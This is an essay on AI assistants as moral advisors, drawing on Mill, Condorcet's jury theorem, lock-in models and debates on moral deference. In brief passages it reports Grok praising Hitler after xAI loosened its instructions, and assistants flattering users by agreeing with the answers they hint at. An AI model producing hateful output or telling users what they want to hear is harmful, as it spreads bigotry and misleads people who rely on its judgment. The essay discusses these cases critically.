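Giubilini and Savulescu treat human error as a reason to build an artificial moral advisor. They argue that people fail in three ways. People lack information, as when someone who cares about recycling puts a cup in the wrong bin. They depart from their own principles, as when racist intuitions distort the judgments of egalitarians. And they know what is right but fail to do it. The advisor would be software that gathers the relevant facts, applies the user's moral criteria and tells the user which option fits them best. It would approximate Roderick Firth's ideal observer, except that it would start from the user's values.

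*Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence* (Savulescu and Maslen, 2015) proposed an earlier version, an AI that would warn people of their biases and advise them based on their own values. *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* (Klincewicz, 2016) quotes the details of how it might reach its verdicts. The user gives each value on a list a weight between 0 and 1. The program then scores every available action on each value, from 1 if the action fully upholds it to −1 if it fully compromises it, and multiplies each score by that value's weight.

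Savulescu and Maslen imagine a man who gives a weight of 1 to not harming others, 0.5 to obeying the law and 0 to protecting the environment. Suppose he wants to get rid of an old sofa and can either dump it in a wood, where it will hurt nobody, or pay someone to collect it. Dumping scores 0 on harm, −1 on legality and −1 on the environment, for a weighted total of −0.5. Collection scores 0, 1 and 1, for a total of 0.5, so the program recommends collection. If no law forbade dumping, both options would total 0, and the program would no longer recommend collection over dumping.

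Klincewicz gives a harsher example of this problem with advice that starts from the user's own values. John, whose parents and friends taught him to despise Chinese people, sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese man. He gives fairness and benevolence the highest weights, and the adviser recommends reporting the officer. Klincewicz expects John to do nothing, because John believes he cares a great deal about fairness but doesn't think Chinese people count in such situations.

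Giubilini and Savulescu have a partial answer. They would have experts program "moral filters" into every adviser, limits that no user could remove, such as a refusal to advise killing or stealing. Within those limits, a Catholic could use an adviser set up by Catholic experts, and a utilitarian (who judges acts by how much good they do for everyone) could use a different one. They also expect the advice to sometimes change people's principles. A user who asks for strict utilitarian advice may hear that she should give away most of her income. She might then decide to give a third of it, or that she isn't a utilitarian.

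A machine of this kind would improve people without making them much more alike, because users with different values would get different verdicts. Its defenders can therefore say that it respects autonomy. Supporters of convergence on today's assistants cannot make that argument as easily, since an ordinary chatbot does not start by asking users how they weigh different values. But a shared default might help John in a way that a tailored adviser can't, because it can include the view that Chinese people count as much as anyone, a value he did not supply. The case for the default then depends on that value being a good one.

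Few readers will worry about this in John's case. Klincewicz wants a machine that argues with John from established moral theories, and he hopes to exploit people's sometimes excessive trust in automated systems. *AI Moral Enhancement* describes more extreme proposals, in which the AI is an oracle that reliably gives the right answer, and rejects them as a mistaken way to think about moral improvement.

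### What it would take to establish the premises

A language model has processed more text than the median person has read, but the premise about information matters only if the assistant passes the relevant facts on accurately and users end up knowing more than before. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Renault and colleagues, whose study Smith cites, found that Grok's replies on X matched human fact-checkers' ratings 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64% of the time. The version of Grok that developers use did about as well as the humans. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) summarises research in *Science* which found that chatbots were most convincing when they packed their arguments with information, but that the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate. So the more persuasive an assistant is, the less safely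 one can assume that it is informing people. To establish the premise, researchers would have to check the factual claims in ordinary moral advice and compare them with what users believed beforehand.

The premise about self-interest is true in the obvious sense that Jason and his sister-in-law both had a stake in whether his dirty T-shirt was disrespectful, and the chatbot had none. But a judge without a stake can still be unfair after hearing only one side, and a chatbot normally hears only one. It also comes from a company that wants its customers to return. Researchers could test a chatbot's fairness directly by describing the same quarrel to it twice, once from each person's standpoint, and seeing whether its verdict changed.

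Ordinary use of the main assistants suggests that developers have largely removed open bigotry, but it could return if they stopped keeping it out. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* describes how xAI told Grok in 2025 not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Within days the chatbot was praising Hitler, and the company had to reverse many of the changes. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at the same magazine, put 15 questions to three chatbots and found that they tended to express liberal, secular values even in languages whose speakers mostly do not share them. That is reassuring about hatred of minorities, at least to liberals, but it also means that convergence would change much more than people's prejudices outside liberal societies. The premise would also have to cover prejudice that no longer shows openly to count fully in favour of the defaults.

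There is good evidence that people adopt views from chatbots, but it does not show that their views improve as a result. The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,500 people consulted an AI while writing about issues such as the death penalty. They largely moved toward the AI's position, even when the researchers had warned them that it was biased. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) gives a cleaner example. Some participants talked to a model that favoured moral rules and duties, and others to one that favoured the best overall consequences. Compared with a control group, the duty-minded model raised people's leaning toward duties by about 0.77 standard deviations and lowered their leaning toward consequences by about 0.75. The other model raised their leaning toward consequences by 0.67 and barely changed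 their leaning toward duties. People evidently move toward whichever view a model favours, so the quality of the default matters all the more.

Whether they act on it is less certain. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 people. The participants who made the decisions chose how much of a £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first talked it over with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither the AI's advice nor the human advice changed what they did with the money. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits, and that changing public opinion durably and at scale will stay difficult. The premise needs evidence that ordinary defaults, not tuned for an experiment, change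 moral views for months and affect conduct as well as ratings.

The argument also depends heavily on how chatbots compare with people's present sources of moral influence. Smith collects research suggesting that social media is a poor one. Brady and colleagues studied 12.7 million tweets and found that people who received likes and shares for expressing moral outrage went on to express more of it. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking algorithm amplified hostile posts about political opponents, and that these posts made users feel worse about those opponents. If an hour with a chatbot replaces an hour of social media, the chatbot doesn't have to be a very good moral influence to be an improvement.

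Williams himself gives a reason for caution about extending this argument to values. In *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy?* (Public Seminar, 2025), he argues that critics of social media overstate how easily the public is manipulated and overlook a real gap between the cultural preferences of elites and those of many voters. If feeds mostly reveal what people already think, taking the feeds away will not change their views much. And if the gap is a real difference in values, a technology that moves people toward expert opinion may replace the public's values with those of the elite without correcting any mistake.

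The assistant doesn't always replace the feed, either. The man with the house savings could have asked a friend who knew his girlfriend. He did ask Reddit, where strangers bluntly told him he sounded selfish, and they may have been closer to the truth than the language model that called his anxiety understandable. Experiments on this premise would have to compare an assistant with a friend, a feed and an hour's thought, because comparing it with no advice would show little about what people give up by asking it.

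Even if all five premises hold, the people furthest from the default gain most only if their distance from it is a sign of error. It often is, as with John and with the manager who threw out applications from people with foreign names. But moral reformers also start far from everyone else. When John Woolman became confident that slavery was wrong, thousands around him took part in it without seeming troubled, and a chatbot trained on the books and newspapers of his day would probably have nudged him back toward their view. A defender of convergence can reply that for every Woolman, many people have unusual moral views that are merely cruel, so the average would still have risen. That may well be true of his own generation, but much of the improvement in later generations came from people who had not moved toward the middle.

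## Mill's objection to consensus, applied to agreement formed around AI answers

In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), Mill gives four reasons for letting people express any opinion, however wrong it looks to everyone else. The unpopular opinion may be true, as John Woolman's view of slavery was when only a minority held it. If it is false, it may still contain part of the truth. If the accepted opinion is the whole truth, people who never hear it challenged will hold it as a prejudice, without knowing its grounds. In time it will also lose its meaning for them and stop affecting how they live.

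Mill was writing against governments and intolerant neighbours, but nobody is silenced when a million people take similar advice from an assistant, and each can ask for the opposite view at any time. Blasi (2024), in *Is John Stuart Mill's On Liberty Obsolete?*, raises the broader concern that digital technology may have undermined some of the factual assumptions behind Mill's argument.

Still, much of the chapter's argument applies even without censorship. Mill says that an accepted truth becomes a prejudice unless people actually contest it, even if they are free to. He also thought that open conflict between half-truths did less harm than "the quiet suppression of half" of the truth.

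### When the unpopular view is right, or partly right

Mill's most telling example of mistaken judgment is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. Mill thought no ruler ever had better grounds for trusting his own judgment, yet the emperor persecuted the Christians because he sincerely believed their religion would dissolve Roman society. For Mill, "ages are no more infallible than individuals", so nobody's confidence justifies deciding a question for others without letting them hear the other side.

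The people who write an assistant's principles are also well-meaning and limited by the views of their time, but they don't stop anyone from disagreeing. When their assistant gives a verdict and leaves out the case against it, they do at most a mild version of what Mill condemned.

But a view can die out without persecution. In the earlier example about caring for an ailing parent, everyone who kept consulting the assistant ended up near its default. A woman who rated the duty far above the default would drift down in the same way, although nobody had refuted her or forbidden her view.

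Mill wrote that social stigma in Victorian England led people to disguise their heretical opinions, which survived among a few studious people but never reached the general public. Private advice from a polite chatbot carries no stigma, so dissenters have less reason to hide their opinions. But the advice may change those opinions, which stigma left intact.

Committed reformers such as Woolman are probably hard to sway in this way. Their half-persuaded neighbours are more likely to be swayed, and without those neighbours the reformers would have stayed alone.

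Mill thought it more common for the accepted view and its rival each to hold part of the truth. Educated people in the eighteenth century greatly admired modern civilisation, but Rousseau praised the simple life and attacked the hypocrisies of polite society. Mill judged that the prevailing opinion was closer to the truth than Rousseau's. Yet Rousseau recognised truths that the prevailing opinion lacked, and people kept some of them after his exaggerations had faded.

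Rousseau's case is a problem for the argument that convergence is benign. Everyone who moved from his position toward the better average view would have reduced their own error, but society would have lost what only he was supplying. On great open questions, such as liberty against discipline, Mill would give extra encouragement to whichever side is in the minority. The default that Chen and colleagues found, which favours personal growth over connection, encourages the same side everywhere. That side may be right in most of the dilemmas they collected, but someone who thinks that people owe something to the town that raised them would still have a point that the default tends to leave out.

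Researchers can measure how much assistants leave out when people can list the valid answers. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs, and the models gave only Euclid's. When the researchers asked a hundred times for a text about a famous physicist, the models named about 6% of the physicists on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. Asking for alternatives recovered some of the missing answers, but a large gap remained.

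Because every answer was correct, the result bears on Mill's second reason. Proofs and physicists are very different from moral reasons, but *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* found a similar narrowness in models' moral values. A user who asks an assistant for the other side may therefore get only the best-known part of it.

### Dead dogma

Mill's third and fourth reasons assume that the accepted opinion is entirely true. He warns that without full and fearless discussion people will hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". He grants that a student can learn geometry without meeting an opponent, since all the arguments are on one side. But on a disputed moral question the truth depends on weighing conflicting reasons, so he argues that "he who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that".

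Suppose an assistant tells the manager who passed over applicants with foreign names that this is unfair, and he accepts it. A month later a colleague remarks that customers like dealing with people who have local names. If the manager never understood why the practice was unfair, he has no answer and may return to it. Mill expected this of beliefs held without conviction, which "give way before the slightest semblance of an argument". Philosophers disagree about whether taking a moral belief on trust is a fault in itself, but Mill's point here is partly practical. The improvement may not last, and a chatbot with a different default could undo it just as easily. Hedoin's related worry in *AI and Individuality* is that AI may change how people make ideas their own.

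A supporter of convergence can reply that most people already hold most of their moral beliefs this way. Mill himself says that ninety-nine in a hundred educated people, even those who argue fluently, have never put themselves in the place of those who disagree with them. The manager probably didn't reason his way to his old view either. So the objection counts against convergence only if assistants leave people with fewer reasons than the parents, friends and feeds they partly replace. Assistants could easily leave people with more, since an assistant will explain its answer at any length and most parents won't. Experiments on how people take up advice can test whether users absorb the explanation or only the verdict.

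Mill's fourth reason is that beliefs nobody challenges can lose their influence on conduct. He observed that Christians of his day sincerely believed that the poor are blessed and that they should love their neighbours as themselves, yet scarcely one in a thousand judged his own conduct by these maxims. They followed the customs of their nation and class, and used the maxims only to praise what they already did. The early Christians, who had to defend their creed against enemies, lived by it.

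The same might happen to phrases that assistants favour, such as "healthy boundaries". People might repeat the phrase and apply it to whatever they already wanted to do. The lottery experiment described earlier only weakly supports this worry, because human advice also left people's giving unchanged.

Mill's comparison may also fail here, because a sermon offers general maxims and leaves the listener to apply them, while people usually ask an assistant about a particular situation, such as a quarrel or a sick parent. The assistant's answer connects the principle to conduct. But because the assistant applies the principle for them, people who ask about many quarrels may behave better in each one without learning to judge a new one themselves.

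### Settled questions and the search for an opponent

Mill expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as mankind improved, and he thought human well-being could almost be measured by the number and weight of uncontested truths. He considered the loss of live opposition a serious drawback, but thought the benefit of agreeing on a truth outweighed it. This concession considerably weakens the objection to AI consensus that critics sometimes draw from him.

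Mill says that consolidating opinion is as dangerous when the opinion is false as it is healthy when the opinion is true. He also says that people may rely on an opinion when others have had every chance to refute it and have failed. The belief that a foreign name is no reason to reject an applicant has arguably passed that test, since people argued about racial equality for generations. No comparable debate has established that a person should generally prefer a new city to old friends. An assistant that leads users to converge on the first belief is spreading the result of a debate, but if it leads them to converge on the second, it is ending a debate that had hardly begun.

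Mill wanted teachers of settled truths to find a substitute for opponents, some way to press the difficulties of a question on the learner as an opponent "eager for his conversion" would. His model was Socrates, who questioned people until they saw that they did not understand the opinions they professed. He thought less of the formal debates in medieval schools, which made students master both sides but took their premises from authority.

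An assistant that argues the other side is an obvious response to Mill's objection. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CONSIDER, a prototype designed on Mill's principles that presents a single user with a reasoned opposing opinion on a divisive question. Many people avoid such arguments with other people because they fear losing friends or reputation, and a private conversation with software removes most of that risk.

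The designers want users to understand their own values better, not to move toward the middle. They point out that someone who goes from 7 to 4 on a scale of opinions about immigration after a short chat may have reconsidered, grown tired, or deferred to a confident source, and the number is the same in each case. The paper describes the design and its risks, but the effect on users has not yet been shown.

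Mill might have had reservations about agreement formed around AI answers. He says that a person must hear opposing arguments from people "who actually believe them", not just from teachers who add their own refutations. A language model can supply the effort this requires, since it will argue almost any position as hard as the user likes. But someone who holds a view because of what has happened to her will raise points that a summary of her side omits, and Kirsten and colleagues' results suggest that a model tends to return to the standard points.

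Still, Mill accepts an imaginary opponent where no real one exists, supplied with the best arguments that "the most skilful devil's advocate can conjure up". By that standard, an AI opponent is good for questions on which everyone already agrees, but second best when a neighbour would willingly disagree in person.

The harder problem is getting people to use a program that argues against them. Woolman brought up slavery with people who would have preferred to talk about something else. But someone who holds a belief as dead dogma feels no need for an opponent, so she won't open such a program, and an ordinary assistant will normally answer only the question she asked. For this to work at scale, the opposing case would have to be part of an assistant's default answers.

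### How a better-informed public can make worse decisions

Mill's first reason has a mathematical counterpart in a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and the voters judge independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. Because the voters err independently, those who are wrong rarely make up a majority.

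If 101 people judge independently and are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all instead follow an adviser who is right 80% of the time, the average person improves from 60% to 80%, but the majority falls from 98% to 80%, because everyone is wrong when the adviser is wrong.

Full obedience is unrealistic, but much less copying has nearly the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a model in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with some probability and otherwise judges alone. Applied to the 101 people, it gives these results, first for people who are right 60% of the time on their own, and then for people who are right only 40% of the time:

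| Chance that a person copies the adviser | Average person (60% alone) | Majority (60% alone) | Average person (40% alone) | Majority (40% alone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 98% | 40% | 2% |
| 10% | 62% | 96% | 44% | 17% |
| 20% | 64% | 87% | 48% | 53% |
| 50% | 70% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the columns for the more competent group, the majority loses most of its accuracy at low rates of copying. When the adviser is wrong and a fifth of the people copy it, 60% of the others are still right, so about 48% of the whole group has the correct answer, just short of a majority. Copying at that rate raises the average person's accuracy by only four points and lowers the majority's by eleven.

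The theorem requires a correct answer that does not depend on the vote, which either moral realism or some constructivist accounts of moral truth would supply. The theorem matters most where a society actually pools its moral judgments, as in a referendum on assisted dying.

The 98% figure is also too high for real voters, who are never independent. They read the same reports and share a language and its concepts, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such common causes usually lead people to make the same mistakes. An adviser therefore removes less independence than the example suggests, because voters had less to begin with.

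People might consult several assistants to recover some independence. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives a formula for how far a user can trust a unanimous panel of independent advisers. If three such advisers are each right 80% of the time, their unanimous answer is right about 98% of the time. If the three always make the same mistakes, their unanimous answer is right only 80% of the time, and the user cannot tell from the answers which case applies.

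Available tests suggest that real assistants' answers are far from independent. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. The models tested are older, and forecasting is not moral judgment. But *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports a similar result for a more open-ended task, in which twelve leading models from four companies proposed new scientific hypotheses. Asking several models added little variety over asking one repeatedly.

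Agreement can also come from imitation. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes AI agents that analysed financial data and reached varied results. After the researchers showed them examples of good analyses, the spread of results shrank by 80 to 99% within each group of agents that converged on the same kind of measure. On one question, 87% of the agents that had measured trading in dollars switched to counting shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars, though they had no analytical reason to swap measures.

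### The assistant of 1800

The right-hand columns of the table show the reply to the jury argument, which is that moral mistakes are often shared. If a society teaches nearly everyone the same prejudice, each person may be right only 40% of the time on questions that involve it, and adding voters then makes the majority less likely to be right. The majority of the 101 is right about 2% of the time. If everyone follows an adviser who is right 80% of the time, the average person and the majority are both right 80% of the time. Independence doesn't help on such questions, because people who judge independently were still taught the same prejudice.

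The outcome therefore turns on whether the adviser shares the prejudice.

If a company in 1800 had built an assistant from the respectable opinion of that year, as found in sermons, law reports, newspapers and educated letters, it would have improved the average person's moral views on many questions. It would probably have advised restraint to a master who asked how hard he could beat an apprentice. But it would have told a wife who asked whether she could keep her own wages that they belonged to her husband, as English law held until 1870. And it might well have called slavery, which Parliament was still debating, a matter on which reasonable people differ.

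On the wife's question, the assistant and the public are both wrong. Nearly everyone already holds the error, so the assistant's influence falls on the few who have begun to doubt it, such as readers of Mary Wollstonecraft. The chatbot that would have nudged Woolman back works the same way. An adviser that is right 80% of the time can therefore be wrong almost every time on the questions where its era is most mistaken and society most needs dissenters. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) makes the general point that shared errors can wipe out a majority's advantage or reverse it.

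Today's assistants have some advantages over the imagined assistant of 1800. They have learned from the writings of reformers who won, and from two centuries of embarrassment about those who resisted them. A company could also train its assistant to point out where present opinion might be wrong. But the assistant of 1800 would have known about earlier reformers too, and would have taken them as proof of its own age's progress. Some people now think later generations will see the treatment of farm animals as we see slavery. Nobody can check this in advance, so the safest policy is probably to keep such minorities arguing, whatever view assistants give by default.

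### Whether beliefs could lock in

The assistant of 1800 would do lasting harm only if it were never updated. Companies retrain their models on newer writing, which should allow the models' moral views to change. But the newer writing may come from people whom the older models have influenced.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) mathematically models this feedback loop between people and AI. Suppose Ann suspects, on slight evidence, that lending money to friends is a mistake. An assistant learns from her and others, and its answers begin to lean that way. Ann takes its answer as independent confirmation, although it partly reflects her own opinion, and grows more confident. The next version learns from her greater confidence, and everyone counts the same slight evidence again.

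Whether this process locks in a false belief depends on the product of three numbers: how many users there are, how much weight the AI gives each user's belief, and how much weight each user gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. If the product is below 1, repeated evidence leads everyone toward the truth. If it is above 1, the whole group is certain to settle on a false belief. With 100 users, this happens if both weights exceed 0.1. With millions of users, much smaller weights would be enough, but people and systems usually give each individual belief less weight as the group grows, so a large number of users does not guarantee lock-in.

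The model leaves out forces that work against lock-in, such as fact-checking, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. It also assumes that each person keeps privately measuring the thing in question. Moral questions have no such clear measurements, and the nearest equivalent is probably experience, such as what happened to Ann's friendships when she lent money. If people have less independent evidence about morals than about facts, the loop can lock in their moral views more easily.

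The researchers then simulated the loop with 100 agents on four contested topics from Reddit, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the agents consulted an authority that had read all their opinions, then revised their own. Over 200 rounds, the opinions clustered near one extreme or the other. The simulation shows how such a group can lock into a view, but it is weak evidence about people because the same small OpenAI model played every agent and the authority.

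Their evidence from real users comes from WildChat, the collection of chatbot conversations mentioned earlier, which covers about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' own messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If the loop exists, variety should turn downward when a new version of the model arrives. On their main measure, it did at all three updates they could examine. Over the whole year, though, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed downward after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

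Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they do not know why the drops happened. Something else could have changed around the same dates. The measure also tracks which ideas people bring up, not what they believe about them, and two people who write about abortion may hold opposite views.

Later work has given mixed results. Spiro looked for AI influence in human forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but movement toward the true outcome explained the shift. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the forecasters were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. Spiro also found that people's errors resembled the models' errors before ChatGPT existed, which suggests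 the models had learned human biases. That comparison rests on only five categories of question. If the same pattern holds for moral views, assistants would mostly strengthen mistakes people already make.

Mixing people with AI may protect variety. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reviews an experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity as they revised one another's stories, while mixed groups kept more of it. Other research, cited in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), found that people's work stayed more uniform even after they lost access to AI. The same paper reports that more varied AI agents and closer interaction between people and AI helped groups stay diverse when writing stories and hypotheses.

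None of this settles the moral case, because stories have no wrong answers to lock in. Qiu and colleagues suggest a trial in which a browser extension alters chatbots' answers for randomly chosen people. Over a year, such a trial could give one group the ordinary default on moral questions and another group the default together with the best case against it. This would test both the fear of lock-in and Mill's remedy.

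## The objection that moral beliefs should not be taken on trust

Mill feared that people who hold a true belief as dead dogma would drop it at the first objection or stop living by it. Other critics object to moral deference itself (taking a moral belief on someone's word), even if the belief lasts and the person acts on it faithfully.

Physicists tell the public that solid matter is mostly empty space, and people who could never check this are right to believe them. Moral claims seem different. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, considers someone who wonders whether it is wrong to eat meat. She can take a friend's word that animals suffer. But if she believes that eating meat is wrong only because the friend says so, she seems to have skipped something she should have done herself.

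A sceptic might say there is no moral knowledge for a friend to pass on. Hills replies that such a sceptic should stop making moral judgments altogether, but people who won't take a friend's word usually still want to make up their own minds.

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps gives directions. He thinks something would be wrong with relying on it even if its users knew it was reliable. His objection therefore also applies to AI assistants whose moral defaults are correct.

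Howell thinks that whether a person defers depends on what sustains her belief. If a friend's remark leads her to see for herself why a joke was cruel, she no longer relies on the friend. He also thinks some kinds of deference are worse than others. Accepting that eating fish is wrong because an adviser knows more about what fish can feel seems harmless, since this is really trust about biology. It is more troubling if a man who values both honesty and honouring his parents asks his priest whether to lie to them about how well they raised him, because he cannot tell which value should take priority. The worst case is a person who adopts a new value because someone told him to.

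### What the person who defers lacks

Take the manager who used to pass over applicants with foreign names. Suppose he has no false beliefs about them, and accepts on an assistant's word alone that a name is no reason to reject anyone. He now has the right verdict. Hills would say he lacks moral understanding, a grasp of why a moral claim holds that is good enough to apply the reasons to new cases. She breaks this down into six abilities. In the manager's case, he would have to be able to:

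1. follow someone else's explanation of why rejecting people for their names is wrong;
2. explain it in his own words;
3. reach that verdict himself from the fact that a name shows nothing about how well someone will work;
4. reach a similar verdict from a similar fact, for instance that it is wrong to reject a warehouse packer for his accent, which shows nothing about how well he packs;
5. give the right reason for the verdict about names;
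6. give the right reason for the verdict about accents.

An unexplained answer from an assistant guarantees none of these. The fourth matters most to other people, because a manager who has learned only not to reject people for their names may still reject them for their accents.

Hills also thinks that deference affects how much credit an action deserves. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give the right change, one from duty and the other from self-interest. Hills adds a third, who gives the right change because someone told him it was right. He means well, but he does not act for the reasons that make his act right, so she denies that it has moral worth. Howell disagrees, arguing that a girl who learns from her priest that lying is wrong can later tell the truth because lying is wrong, without thinking of the priest.

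The applicants get their interviews either way, so this dispute doesn't affect them. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) compares relying on moral testimony to seeing a drowning child, being a poor swimmer, and calling to a friend to jump in. It would be strange to worry about whether the person who called for help earned full credit for the rescue.

Howell's own explanation is that a virtue is a settled disposition of character in which beliefs, feelings and motives support one another, and a belief taken on trust often comes without the matching feelings and motives. A person can accept an expert's word that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera and still have no wish to hear it. Similarly, the manager might interview the applicants because he believes he should, but resent the time and feel relieved when one fails to turn up. This does affect the applicants, who will probably notice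 that he doesn't want them there.

Roger Crisp similarly argues that deference conflicts with practical wisdom, the trained ability to see what a situation calls for. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, replies that a method of judging can fall short of a wise person's without being improper. People often rely on gut feelings they cannot explain, and few philosophers object, though a wise person would not judge that way either. Hills accepts a similar point about people who are not fully virtuous. A temperate person would have one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one should not do the same. Likewise, some people should practise judging for themselves, while others would do better to find a good adviser and follow their advice.

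Howell concedes that people should often defer, and claims only that it would be better if they had reached the belief another way. Even this claim needs qualifying, because the manager's old preference for familiar names fitted well with his feelings, his habits and his sense of who belonged in the firm. Any correction will fit less well at first, however he comes by it, so how well a belief fits the rest of his character is weak evidence of whether he should keep it.

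### When trust is the responsible choice

Sarah McGrath offers a different explanation, that we cannot tell who the moral experts are. We can check a weather forecaster against the weather, but we can check a moral adviser only by working out the moral answers ourselves. Sliwa points out that if this is a problem, it applies equally to trusting our own moral judgment, which we cannot check independently either. We also don't require an independent check in other areas. For example, we believe other people's reports of what they saw, although we can test their eyesight only by using our own.

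A user could test an assistant on moral questions she is already sure about, and trust it on others if it does well. Howell thinks this can work with a human adviser. This works less well with an assistant that tends to agree with its users, because it may pass the test by giving the answer she hinted at.

Doubts about reliability don't fully explain the objection, though. Howell imagines a man with amnesia who learns that he used to think abortion was wrong. He would be right to trust his former self about his wife's name, but it seems odd for him to adopt the view on abortion just because he once held it. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* gives another explanation, that moral deference looks suspicious because it is deference to an equal. If so, the suspicion should disappear when the adviser is plainly better placed to judge, as supporters of convergence think an assistant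 is.

David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that, other things being equal, people must minimise their risk of doing wrong. If the manager has good reason to think that an assistant judges hiring questions better than he does, relying on his own judgment puts applicants at greater risk of being wronged for the sake of his independence. Enoch therefore thinks deferring can be admirable, and sometimes obligatory. He still grants that there is something "fishy" about it, which he explains by the emotions we expect to accompany moral judgment. These should respond to what makes an act wrong, such as a qualified person's humiliation, and not just to the fact that it is wrong.

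Sliwa thinks strange examples have misled philosophers, such as a man who phones a friend to ask whether saving a drowning child is worth ruining his suit. We are disturbed that he had to ask, but since he doesn't know, phoning is the best thing he can do. Her ordinary example is a couple, Tom and Sara, whose parents are paying for their wedding. Sara's parents have less money and have offered less than half the cost, and the couple wonder whether it is fair to ask Tom's parents for more. They would benefit if it were, so they don't trust their own judgment and ask a friend. Sliwa also thinks some people become better through experience than others at spotting unfairness, as doctors do at reading X-rays. Hills reports a similar case from the philosopher Karen Jones, about Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at noticing it. Jones thinks he should have believed the women who could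 spot it.

However, Sliwa rejects taking anyone's word on disputed questions. Someone buying a painting that may be a Monet cannot settle the matter by believing one expert when equally distinguished experts disagree, and she says the same about eating meat. Fileva suspects that this leaves very few cases in which Sliwa can defend taking someone's word, because a person should not have had to ask about an easy question, and the answer to a controversial one is not reliable enough to believe.

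But many questions are like Tom and Sara's, neither obvious nor publicly controversial, and they resemble much of what people ask assistants. Sliwa's argument therefore supports trusting a good assistant about a family quarrel much more strongly than it supports trusting one about eating meat, even if the default on meat is correct.

Fileva also argues, against Sliwa, that moral deference needs a special justification, such as high stakes or one's own bias, whereas most other deference does not. Nobody minds if a diner lets a friend work out the tip because she can't be bothered, but convenience does not seem a good enough reason to let a friend decide whether a war is just. Many people probably ask AI assistants moral questions because it is easy, and that reason would not meet Fileva's standard.

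### Full deference, partial deference and finding reasons

A person can do more with an assistant's answer than accept it or ignore it. Suppose a woman is right about questions like whether eating meat is wrong 70% of the time, the assistant is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. She starts with no leaning either way and concludes after reflection that eating meat is fine, but the assistant answers that it is wrong.

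With full deference, she drops her own conclusion and is 80% confident that eating meat is wrong. With partial deference, she treats the answer as evidence and weighs it against her own. If eating meat is wrong, the chance that she would err and the assistant would not is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If it is fine, the chance that the assistant would err and she would not is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. So the probability that it is wrong is 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or about 63%. She still changes her mind, but she is much less confident than she would be if she relied on the assistant's record alone. Sliwa thinks even ordinary trust works partly this way. If a good doctor recommended cyanide for a headache, a sensible patient would weigh that advice against everything else she knows about cyanide.

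She can also act on the answer without believing it. Howell describes a man who wears the shirt his wife recommends without forming a view about whether it looks best. Howell suspects that this is less innocent in moral matters. But giving up meat wrongs nobody even if eating it is permissible, so on Enoch's principle she has a reason to give it up while undecided.

She can also use the answer to find reasons that she then judges for herself, in which case she isn't deferring. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, call this inspiration and illustrate it with two people planning a walk. One can tell the other that it is raining, or inspire her by pointing to the window and letting her look. Inspiration does not require a knowledgeable source. In another example, a biologist's colleague jokes, as he always does, that she has botched her statistics, and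 she thinks back over her draft and finds a real mistake. So an assistant could help someone see a moral reason even if it has no moral understanding.

Philosophers disagree about where deferring to someone's moral view ends and learning from their reasons begins. *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons* (Jones and Schroeter 2014) reports the objection that passing on reasons is arguing or instructing rather than testifying. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce understanding when it is a cooperative exchange.

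Howell's app answers only yes or no, whereas AI assistants usually explain themselves, so the manager would probably hear why names are irrelevant. But he could memorise the explanation as easily as the verdict. Hills compares moral understanding to riding a bicycle, which people learn by practice and hardly ever from a description.

### Assistants that ask questions

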